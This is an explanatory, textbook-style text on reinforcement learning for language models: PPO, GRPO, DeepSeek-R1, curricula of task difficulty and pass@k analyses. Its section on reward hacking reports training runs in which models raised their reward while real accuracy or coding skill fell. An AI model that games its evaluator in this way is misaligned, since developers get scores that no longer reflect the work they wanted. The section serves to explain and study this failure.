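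Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while removing the limit averaged −0.39, mainly because the policy scored far below random on one task. The best alternative, a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ), averaged 0.74. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models. Unlimited updates can be harmful beyond these tasks, however, and PPO became widely used for fine-tuning chatbots with rewards.

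### GRPO and the group of eight

When developers use PPO on a language model, the value function is typically a second model of about the same size, which takes up memory and needs training of its own. It also has a hard task, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without the value model. For each question, the program samples a group of answers and uses their average reward as the baseline. It keeps PPO's clipping and sets the advantage of answer i to

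Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model gives eight answers to 17 × 23 and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The eight advantages add up to zero.

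| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The program adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. If the model got everything right or everything wrong, the group therefore produces no update, except through any separate penalty in the objective.

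A model therefore learns almost nothing from a very hard task. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, only about one group of eight in 1,250 contains a correct answer. The other 1,249 groups use computing power without changing the model's answers. Researchers call this the sparse reward problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe the signal as sparse but precise, and conclude that the base model needs a reasonable chance of getting the question right before training starts. Small models may never earn a reward. One remedy is to select tasks by the model's pass rate.

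Dropping the value model saves a good deal of memory. GRPO keeps two sets of model weights in memory and PPO keeps three, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It is less clear whether GRPO also learns better. DeepSeek compared the two methods on the MATH benchmark in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common setting of λ = 0.95, but nearly as well at λ = 1. A likely reason is the length of the answers. At λ = 0.95, an error 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6 per cent of its size, so the advantage of an early token depends almost entirely on the value model's estimates. These estimates are hard to get right when the language model may revise its solution later.

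### What a reward conveys

A reward ranks the model's attempts but does not supply a corrected answer. If the six wrong answers to 17 × 23 include 381 and 12, both get −0.58, even though 381 is only one digit off. The update includes the correct answer, 391, only if the model has produced it. Making a wrong answer less probable raises the probability of other answers, including correct ones the model has not tried, but most of the increase goes to answers that were already probable.

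The reward also doesn't identify which parts of an answer deserve credit. A solution that reaches 391 through two errors that cancel out gets +1.73 on every token, including those in the mistaken steps. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace this credit assignment problem to rewards that arrive only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* also tested an alternative in which a second model scores every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This gives more detailed feedback, but the scoring model is itself learned and can make mistakes.

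*DeepSeekMath* compares GRPO with ordinary fine-tuning by writing both gradients as an average of ∇log p over a set of answers, with each term multiplied by a coefficient. In fine-tuning, people choose the answers and every coefficient is 1. In GRPO, the current model generates the answers and the coefficient depends mainly on the advantage, which can be negative.

In an experiment that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight model only on correct answers, sampling those answers from the current model as it changed led to clearly better results than sampling them all from the starting model. The difference appeared late in training, once the current model had diverged from the starting one.

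### DeepSeek-R1

This kind of training, in which a verifier rather than a person scores each answer, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It drew wide attention in January 2025 when DeepSeek released R1 and its experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* that September.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. Two equally weighted rules determined the reward, and neither assessed the quality of the reasoning. One checked the answer, by comparing it with the known result in mathematics or by running the program against test cases in coding. The other checked that the reasoning was between the markers.

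The training run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. It went through its questions about 1.6 times, so the model attempted a typical question 16 or 32 times. If the model started out solving a question once in 10,000 tries and stayed at that rate, it had at most about a 0.3 per cent chance of answering it correctly during the run. Progress on such questions had to come from what the model learned on easier ones.

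The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The average human competitor scored 37.8 per cent, according to the supplement. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. DeepSeek estimates that the run cost about $202,000, excluding pretraining of the base model and assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each processor.

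Test problems in the pretraining data may have inflated some of these scores. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but acknowledges that this would not catch paraphrases. Such leakage should have raised the starting score too, so it probably does not explain most of the 62-point gain.

The paper's most discussed claims are about how the model learned to reason. During training, its answers grew much longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Partway through the run, while solving an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "Wait, wait" and called this an "aha moment" before starting again. Guo and colleagues call this self-evolution and say the model developed strategies on its own once it had the right incentives.

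According to the supplement, words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and increased sharply after step 8,000. But word counts rise when answers get longer, even if the model checks its work no more often per page. The developers also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became much more common.

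According to the supplement, the base model's pretraining text contained a large amount of reasoning in mathematics and code, and some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. The supplement also describes the base model as able to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out and strengthen the good ones. The policy gradient can therefore explain the change without anyone teaching the model to reflect. If solutions that include a check are correct more often, they get positive advantages more often, and checking becomes more common. Researchers still dispute whether such training adds new abilities.

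R1-Zero also had faults that its reward didn't measure. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a wider range of material, and then applied reinforcement learning again. A further reward for staying in one language made the answers more readable but slightly lowered coding performance in a test on a smaller model. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 contest, hardly different from R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies, R1 scored 87.6 per cent, compared with 24.7 for R1-Zero.

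### How practice had changed by 2026

Much of the later work followed R1's approach, and an outside researcher called R1 "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). By 2026, developers were using many variants of GRPO, most of which change how much an update can alter the model or which answers count toward the update.

*DeepSeekMath* penalised the model for drifting from a fixed reference copy, as PPO users commonly did. DeepSeek weakened this penalty for R1-Zero by cutting its coefficient from 0.04 to 0.001 and replacing the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. It also trains a model to use tools while solving mathematics problems, which R1 could not do.

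Clipping has also loosened. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, compared with the 0.2 used by Schulman and colleagues. A token's probability could then grow elevenfold before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further, and clipping placed no effective limit on how far it could fall. Guo and colleagues explain that a low ε removes the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high ε can make training unstable.

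In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes several newer methods. DAPO raises only the upper clipping limit, which lets the probability of rare tokens increase more, and concentrates on questions with a mix of right and wrong answers. The DAPO researchers found that plain GRPO scored far lower in their setting and collapsed. Dr. GRPO corrects a bias towards long answers. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100 tokens. GSPO calculates the probability ratio for the whole answer rather than for each token, which makes training more stable for models that use only some of their weights at a time.

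Another method, on-policy distillation, makes up for how little information the reward provides. The model still writes its own attempts, but a stronger model gives feedback on every token. Verma turned to this method after trying to train a 14-billion-weight model to fix bugs in whole code repositories. Training had become stable, but the model wasn't learning. The developers of the Qwen models report that distillation reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing power that reinforcement learning needed. Distillation requires a teacher that is already better at the task, so the best model has to improve some other way.

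### Reward hacking

Training raises whatever the evaluator measures. If a model can score well without doing what its developers wanted, the policy gradient will strengthen that behaviour too. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. The unwanted behaviour only has to appear in some of the sampled answers and earn them above-average scores.

While developing R1, DeepSeek trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two replies a judge would prefer, for questions without a checkable answer. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, and the training set contained 66,000 pairs of replies. DeepSeek took precautions such as randomizing the order of the two replies and keeping the preferred and rejected replies similar in length. In a run of about 700 steps, the reward still rose while performance on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces fell.

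DeepSeek attributes this to biases in the reward model. The two curves show that the reward no longer tracked overall quality, but they don't identify a particular bias, and a model that practises writing agreeable replies might also lose some programming skill for other reasons. For the final version of R1, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps.

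One way to reduce reward exploitation is to use better verifiers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for mathematics, coding and logic because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. A rule that compares a number with the known answer gives the model much less to exploit than a neural network's score for prose. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a researcher similarly says that mathematics and code suit reward training because their answers can be verified, whereas people's reading preferences are subjective.

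Better verifiers do not remove the problem, because a fixed procedure can also measure the wrong thing. Verma's book covers only rewards computed by a program, yet in one of its runs the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A reward for the final answer alone is sparse, so developers often add points for partial progress, and each addition creates another way to score without solving the task. Verma's remedy was to make the other rewards depend on whether the answer was correct.

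Many tasks have no good verifier. Guo and colleagues give writing as an example and consider large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an unsolved problem. To train R1 on these tasks, they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, which left the model less time to find weaknesses in the evaluator.

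## Choosing task difficulty during reinforcement learning

Under GRPO with a pass/fail reward, a model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all fail or all succeed. In supervised training, even a hard example comes with the right answer, so the model can learn from it at any stage. Developers who use reinforcement learning therefore have more reason to match tasks to the model's ability, and the right difficulty changes as the model improves.

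### Pass rate and the strength of the signal

In the earlier single-weight example, the model answers a problem correctly with probability p. Fine-tuning on the correct answer gives a slope of 1 − p, which is steepest for problems the model almost never solves. A policy gradient uses the correct answer only when the model produces it, so the expected slope is p(1 − p). This is also the variance of a pass/fail reward, and it is highest when the model solves the problem half the time.

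GRPO also needs a group with both right and wrong answers. The chance that eight attempts include both is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p⁸ is the chance that all succeed and (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that all fail.

| Pass rate p | Slope from a correct label, 1 − p | Slope from a reward, p(1 − p) | Chance of a mixed result in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 15% |
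| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 57% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 15% |

With GRPO, the exact pass rate matters less than it appears to from the third column. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the squares of the eight advantages add up to 8 in every mixed group, whether one attempt succeeded or four did. Difficulty then matters mainly through its effect on the last column, where a pass rate of 0.25 is nearly as good as 0.5. Avoiding pass rates near 0 or 1 is therefore more important than getting close to 0.5.

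Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, give another argument for one half. Suppose training penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, with a strength of τ. The KL divergence between the starting model and the best possible policy is then

log(1 − p + p · e^(1/τ)) − p/τ

which is close to p(1 − p)/(2τ²) when τ is large. On this measure, a problem with a pass rate of one half leaves the model the furthest to go. With a weak penalty, however, the peak moves towards harder problems, and at τ = 0.1 it lies at a pass rate of about 0.1. Shi and colleagues offer the argument only as an intuition and say it does not prove that learning is fastest at one half.

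### Earlier curricula in games and robotics

Researchers training game-playing agents and robots faced the same problem before those training language models did. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), Matiisen and colleagues had a teacher program choose tasks for a student network, favouring those where the student's score was changing fastest. Scores are flat on both mastered and impossible tasks, so the teacher avoids those tasks. It also returns to tasks where the score is falling, because the student is forgetting them. An agent trained this way learned to solve a Minecraft maze that it could not solve when trained on the maze directly.

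OpenAI used a simpler rule in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). It trained the hand's controller entirely in simulation, where properties such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers varied at random. Under automatic domain randomization, each property's range starts as a single value. The program regularly tests the controller at the edge of a range, then widens the range if the controller does well and narrows it if the controller does badly. The physical hand later solved the hardest scrambles in 20 per cent of attempts.

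Another line of work generates the training environments themselves. A program that simply looks for environments where the agent fails will produce impossible ones, such as a maze with a walled-off exit. PAIRED, a method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues published in 2020, avoids this by searching for high regret:

regret(π, e) = max over π′ of V(π′, e) − V(π, e)

Here V(π, e) is the average reward of policy π in environment e, and the maximum runs over all possible policies. An impossible maze has a regret of 0 because no policy can do better than the agent. In practice, nobody knows the best policy, so PAIRED trains a second agent and estimates regret as the gap between the two agents' rewards. The environment generator and the second agent both train to widen the gap, while the first agent trains to close it.

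*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) keeps a list of game levels the agent has already played and returns more often to those where the agent's predictions of future reward were furthest off, as measured by temporal-difference errors. It also revisits levels it has not scored for a while, because old scores go out of date. The method needs neither a generator nor a second agent. Later researchers interpreted such prediction errors as a rough estimate of regret.

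Regret and reward variance favour different problems. With a pass/fail reward, a solvable problem has a regret of 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, so regret is greatest when the agent almost never succeeds. An agent trained with GRPO learns very little from such problems. Regret measures how much an agent could gain, whereas reward variance is closer to a measure of how much it can learn from its next few attempts.

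### Filtering by results and moving the target

For language models, the most direct remedy is to discard prompts whose answers all get the same score. DAPO's dynamic sampling generates answers to more prompts than it needs, drops those with uniform scores, and continues until the batch is full. Every update then uses a full batch of prompts the model can learn from, which reduces noise.

Keeping only mixed groups, those with both passes and failures, requires extra generation. At a pass rate of 0.02, only 15 per cent of groups of eight are mixed, so the program has to generate almost seven groups for each one it keeps.

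AdaRFT, the method of Shi and colleagues, avoids repeated sampling by scoring every problem in advance. A separate 7-billion-weight mathematics model attempts each problem 128 times, and the problem's difficulty is 100 times the share of attempts that fail. Training starts with a target difficulty T of 0. At each step, the program takes the 1,024 problems closest to the target, trains on them, and uses their average reward R to move the target:

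new T = T + 50 · tanh(2 · (R − 0.5))

The target difficulty always stays between the lowest and highest difficulty in the data. If the target is 20 and the model solves 70 per cent of the batch, the target rises by 19 points to 39, whereas solving 30 per cent lowers it to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, limits the size of each change because it levels off for large inputs.

Shi and colleagues used PPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, for about 100 steps on three sets of 10,000 competition problems: one mostly hard, one mostly easy and one spread evenly across difficulty levels. Ordinary PPO needed 27 to 72 per cent more steps to match the accuracy that AdaRFT had reached partway through training. Averaged over six benchmarks, final accuracy was 0.7 to 3.9 points higher with AdaRFT for both models, whichever set they were trained on. The gains were larger with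 the hard and even sets.

In a separate test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a target success rate of 0.5 worked better than 0.2 or 0.8. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on the hardest problems produced little progress.

These savings don't include the computation needed to score the problems. Scoring 10,000 problems with 128 attempts each requires 1.28 million answers, while 100 training steps require only about 102,000 if training generates one answer per problem, as in the published algorithm. Developers can reuse the scores in later runs, and 40 attempts per problem usually give a score within 5 points of the full estimate. They could also ask another model to rate the problems' difficulty. GPT-4o's ratings correlated only weakly with measured pass rates (−0.32), but a curriculum that used them still beat ordinary PPO.

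The accuracy gains are less certain than the speed gains, because each setting had only one training run. Cai and Sugiyama (2026), in *VI-CuRL*, tested AdaRFT on the same 1.5-billion-weight model, with problems from the same collection. Average accuracy was 31.0 per cent (± 1.0) with AdaRFT and 31.6 per cent (± 0.4) without a curriculum. VCRL, which selects prompts by the variance of their rewards, reached 31.1 per cent. These results do not support a lasting gain of 3 or 4 points, but Cai and Sugiyama were developing a rival method, and their slightly different set of benchmarks means the test was not an exact replication.

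### Scheduled shifts from easy to hard

Parashar and colleagues presented a method called E2H Reasoner at the ICLR conference in 2026. It sorts tasks into four levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and gradually changes the probability of drawing from each. Unlike AdaRFT, it follows a schedule that developers fix in advance. Parashar and colleagues designed it to avoid two problems with strict stages. A model can forget the easy tasks after they disappear, and it can learn shortcuts from them if they stay too long.

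The Gaussian version of the schedule places the levels at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A marker x moves from 0 to 3 during training, and the program draws from level k with a probability proportional to

exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²), with x = 3 · (t/T)^β

where t is the current step and T the total. A small σ concentrates training on one level at a time, and a β below 1 moves the marker quickly past the easy levels. With both set to 0.5, training starts with 88 per cent trivial and 12 per cent easy problems. A quarter of the way through, it draws about 49 per cent each from the easy and medium levels, and it ends with 88 per cent hard problems.

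A simpler cosine version has no settings. Its probabilities start in the ratio 3:2:1:0, pass through an even mixture halfway, and end at 0:1:2:3.

The main experiments used GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about restacking blocks, and Countdown is a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows percentage accuracy on the hard level of each task.

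| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Hard problems only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| Even mixture | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One level after another | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Cosine schedule | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

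The clearest result is that including easier problems helps, even without ordering them by difficulty. On Blocksworld, the model learned nothing from hard problems alone but reached 26 per cent when trained on an even mixture of difficulties in random order.

The evidence that scheduling beats the even mixture is weaker. Parashar and colleagues' main results use the best of three Gaussian settings for each task, and the best setting differs between Blocksworld and Countdown. On Blocksworld, the other two settings did much worse than random order. The paper also gives a second figure for the even mixture on Blocksworld, 21.1 per cent, so a gap of about 5 points may mean little. The gain on Countdown, from 18 to 41 per cent, is much larger. But on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the schedule scored 46.5 per cent on hard Countdown problems and the even mixture scored 47.9.

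A schedule can also work alongside dynamic sampling. The schedule controls which problems the model tries, and dynamic sampling then removes those that are still too easy or too hard. On medium Blocksworld problems, the cosine schedule reached 15.5 per cent with plain GRPO and 96.4 per cent with DAPO, compared with 89.3 per cent for DAPO alone.

Parashar and colleagues also derive a condition under which a curriculum needs fewer samples than training directly on the hard task. In their example with three stages, the two earlier stages need about 26 and 51 per cent as many samples as the last one, or 77 per cent in total. The curriculum therefore uses fewer samples if direct training would need more than 1.77 times as many as the last stage. Their example assumes a factor of 1.8, which narrowly meets the condition, but only an experiment can establish whether a real task does.

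### Starting near the solution

All of these methods need a supply of easier problems. When there isn't one, developers can make a hard problem easier by starting the model partway through, which roboticists call a reverse curriculum. Florensa and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to put a ring on a peg by starting with the ring almost in place, then moving the starting positions further away as the arm learned.

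For a language model, the equivalent is to supply the first part of a worked solution. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole solution in about 1 per cent of attempts. Given the first 17 steps, it will succeed in 51 per cent, close to the ideal pass rate. The program can supply fewer steps as the model improves.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, object that such a model never has to find the supplied steps itself. In their method, SCRL, another language model turns a reference solution into four subproblems of increasing difficulty, ending with the original problem. The model being trained answers all four in one response. A verifier checks each answer, but the model earns credit only for answers before its first mistake, so right, right, wrong, right earns credit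 for the first two. SCRL then computes GRPO's advantages separately for each subproblem. Half of all attempts use the original problem alone, because the model gets no subproblems when it is tested.

After 300 training steps on 1,024 hard competition problems, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 35.0 per cent on seven benchmarks with SCRL, 30.9 with GRPO and 31.0 with DAPO. DAPO may have helped so little on such hard problems because its filter can only select among successes the model already produces. SCRL's gain over GRPO was smaller for a 14-billion-weight model (1.9 points) and a 3-billion-weight Llama model (0.7 points).

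In further tests on five of the benchmarks, GRPO averaged 40.3 per cent and SCRL 44.2. GRPO scored 41.2 when trained on four times as many hard problems and 41.7 when trained on 4,096 separate subproblems, so extra questions account for only part of the difference. The model still reached 43.9 when it saw all the subproblems but earned a reward only for the last one. Most of the benefit seems to come from laying out the intermediate steps, and very little from scoring them separately. SCRL requires a reference solution for every problem, and its responses were about 50 per cent longer than GRPO's.

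### When a random mixture creates its own order

In theory, a curriculum should greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to learn a task. Suppose a model has to get 20 steps right in a row and has an even chance at each. Only about one attempt in a million will succeed. If the model instead masters each step before the next is added, it needs about two attempts to get each new step right by luck, or 40 in total, plus whatever practice it takes to make each step reliable. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of steps with this curriculum, but doubles with every extra step without it.

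*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (ICML 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of language-model reasoning, two types of curriculum reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. One gradually lengthens the reasoning, and the other gradually removes hints. The proof requires the intermediate stages to be easier for the base model, which may not be true of problems that look easier to a person.

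However, a developer may not need to arrange the stages. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on problems of different lengths in random order. Training only on long problems gives a near-zero gradient at the start. In a mixture, the model earns rewards on short problems first, and what it learns from them lets it solve slightly longer ones. The model progresses steadily to longer problems if each length is only a modest multiple of the one before, but large jumps lead to long plateaus followed by sudden improvement.

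A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves 35 per cent of 10-step problems, 12 per cent of 20-step problems and 0.02 per cent of 80-step problems. If practice on the 10-step and 20-step problems raises its accuracy per step to 98 per cent, it solves 20 per cent of the 80-step problems and can start learning from them. With a mixture of only 5-step and 80-step problems, the model would have to improve by practising on the 5-step ones. These would provide less and less signal as it improved, because it would solve 90 per cent of them by the time it reached 98 per cent accuracy per step.

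Huang and colleagues proved their results for a one-layer network that can already perform each single step and only has to learn to chain steps together. In their experiments on multiplying numbers, training on a full range of lengths gave steady progress, while mixtures with large gaps between lengths led to long delays or lasting plateaus.

### Five schedules and no consistent gain

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, directly tested whether the order of training problems matters. Their problems were artificial, which ensured that the models had not seen the test problems in pretraining. One arithmetic task requires a chain of calculations, such as working out how much rope Alex has from what Joshua and Chris have. Another asks for the sum of a list of quantities. The third is a logic puzzle in which every character either always lies or always tells the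 truth. Difficulty is the number of calculations, quantities or characters in the problem.

The models trained on the lower levels and then faced harder ones as well. In the chain task, for example, they practised on 1 to 5 calculations and took tests with up to 18. Mordig and colleagues compared five schedules:

- all levels in random order
- one level at a time, from easy to hard
- one level at a time, from hard to easy
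- easy problems first, with harder levels joining them
- hard problems first, with easier levels joining them

Every schedule had the same batch size and number of updates. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 9 billion weights, both on worked solutions and with rewards.

No schedule consistently beat random order. With GRPO, the smallest Llama model's accuracy on chains of 11 or more calculations rose from 3 per cent to 27 per cent with random order and 28 per cent with one level at a time from easy to hard. On sums of 16 or more quantities, it rose from 0 to 53 and 52 per cent, respectively. The models' answers were also nearly the same length under every schedule. Each level had only 128 test problems, too few to reliably detect a benefit of a few percentage points but enough to detect one as large as E2H Reasoner's on Countdown.

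### How the findings fit together

These models could already earn rewards without help on many, but not all, of the training levels, which may partly explain this result. Before training, the smallest Llama model solved only 4 to 10 per cent of sums with 7 to 10 quantities. Training in random order still raised this to between 94 and 98 per cent. The model could already solve 59 per cent of the shorter sums, and each level added only one quantity, which is the smooth mixture that Huang and colleagues describe. A model can therefore start with little ability on the hard levels, as long as the mixture includes some problems it can solve and has no large jumps in difficulty above them.

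Some of the successful methods change the proportions of easy and hard problems as well as their order. Over a whole run, E2H Reasoner's schedule with both settings at 0.5 draws about 5 per cent trivial, 22 per cent easy, 42 per cent medium and 31 per cent hard problems, whereas the even mixture draws 25 per cent of each. A fair test of the order would compare the schedule with a random mixture in the same proportions, much as Wu and colleagues did for images with a randomly ordered pool.

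AdaRFT also chooses problems based on the model's current results. Shi and colleagues also tried a fixed schedule that raised the difficulty at a constant rate. Its final accuracy averaged 41.0 per cent over the six settings, compared with 41.2 per cent for ordinary PPO. This agrees with Mordig and colleagues, who did not test adaptive methods. Removing the easiest and hardest problems once, before training, did not clearly improve final accuracy either, perhaps because a problem that is too hard at the start can become useful later.

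Finally, the studies measure different things. Mordig and colleagues compare accuracy after a fixed number of updates and note that a curriculum might still make learning faster. AdaRFT's best-supported benefit is faster training, which may not show in the final score if every model trains for long enough. Counting updates also misses some of the time saved, because models write shorter answers to easier problems. In five of Shi and colleagues' six settings, an average training step took less time with AdaRFT than with ordinary PPO.

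## Does reward training add abilities or select existing ones?

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during reward training. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Alternatively, it may have already been able to solve most of them in one attempt out of many, and training made it succeed more often. Either change would raise the score, which measures how often a single attempt succeeds. To tell the two apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training.

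### Measuring what a model can reach

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k is ordinary accuracy at k = 1, and at large k it is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all.

Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, since each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. Researchers therefore sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

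pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gives eight answers to 17 × 23 and two are correct. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of them, and C(6, 4) = 15 of these contain only wrong answers. The estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79, while pass@1 is 0.25.

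### The crossover

The dispute took its current form when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reward-trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests on coding and on mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

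The pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross if training makes some problems easier and others harder. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

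Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-weight model through a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

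On new problems, the first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Much of the loss therefore came from continuing to train after progress had slowed. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. At k = 256, three finished slightly above the base model on the new problems and three slightly below, while all six were slightly ahead on MATH500, an easier benchmark. Overall, the six were roughly level with the base model rather than worse.

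The lists of solved problems are more informative. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on R1's written solutions scored higher than its base model at every k. The measure can therefore detect new abilities when a model learns from a stronger teacher.

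Lucky guesses may inflate the base models' scores at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest solved problems by hand and found that the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge.

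Such checks are hard to do well. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the solution reaches the right answer, 73. Its method is valid, so it is more than a guess, but a strict marker would not accept it. The coding results are stronger evidence on this point, since a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

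The training run in the table was also short, at 450 steps compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave for future work whether much larger runs could overtake the base model.

### Longer training

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued for longer runs and reported that their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), expands what a model can solve. Verma describes the recipe as more training steps, a broad range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference copy used in the drift penalty. Each reset lets the model move further from where it began. Any gain could come from the length of the run, the range of tasks or the resets, so a study of short runs on mathematics alone cannot rule out a gain from ProRL.

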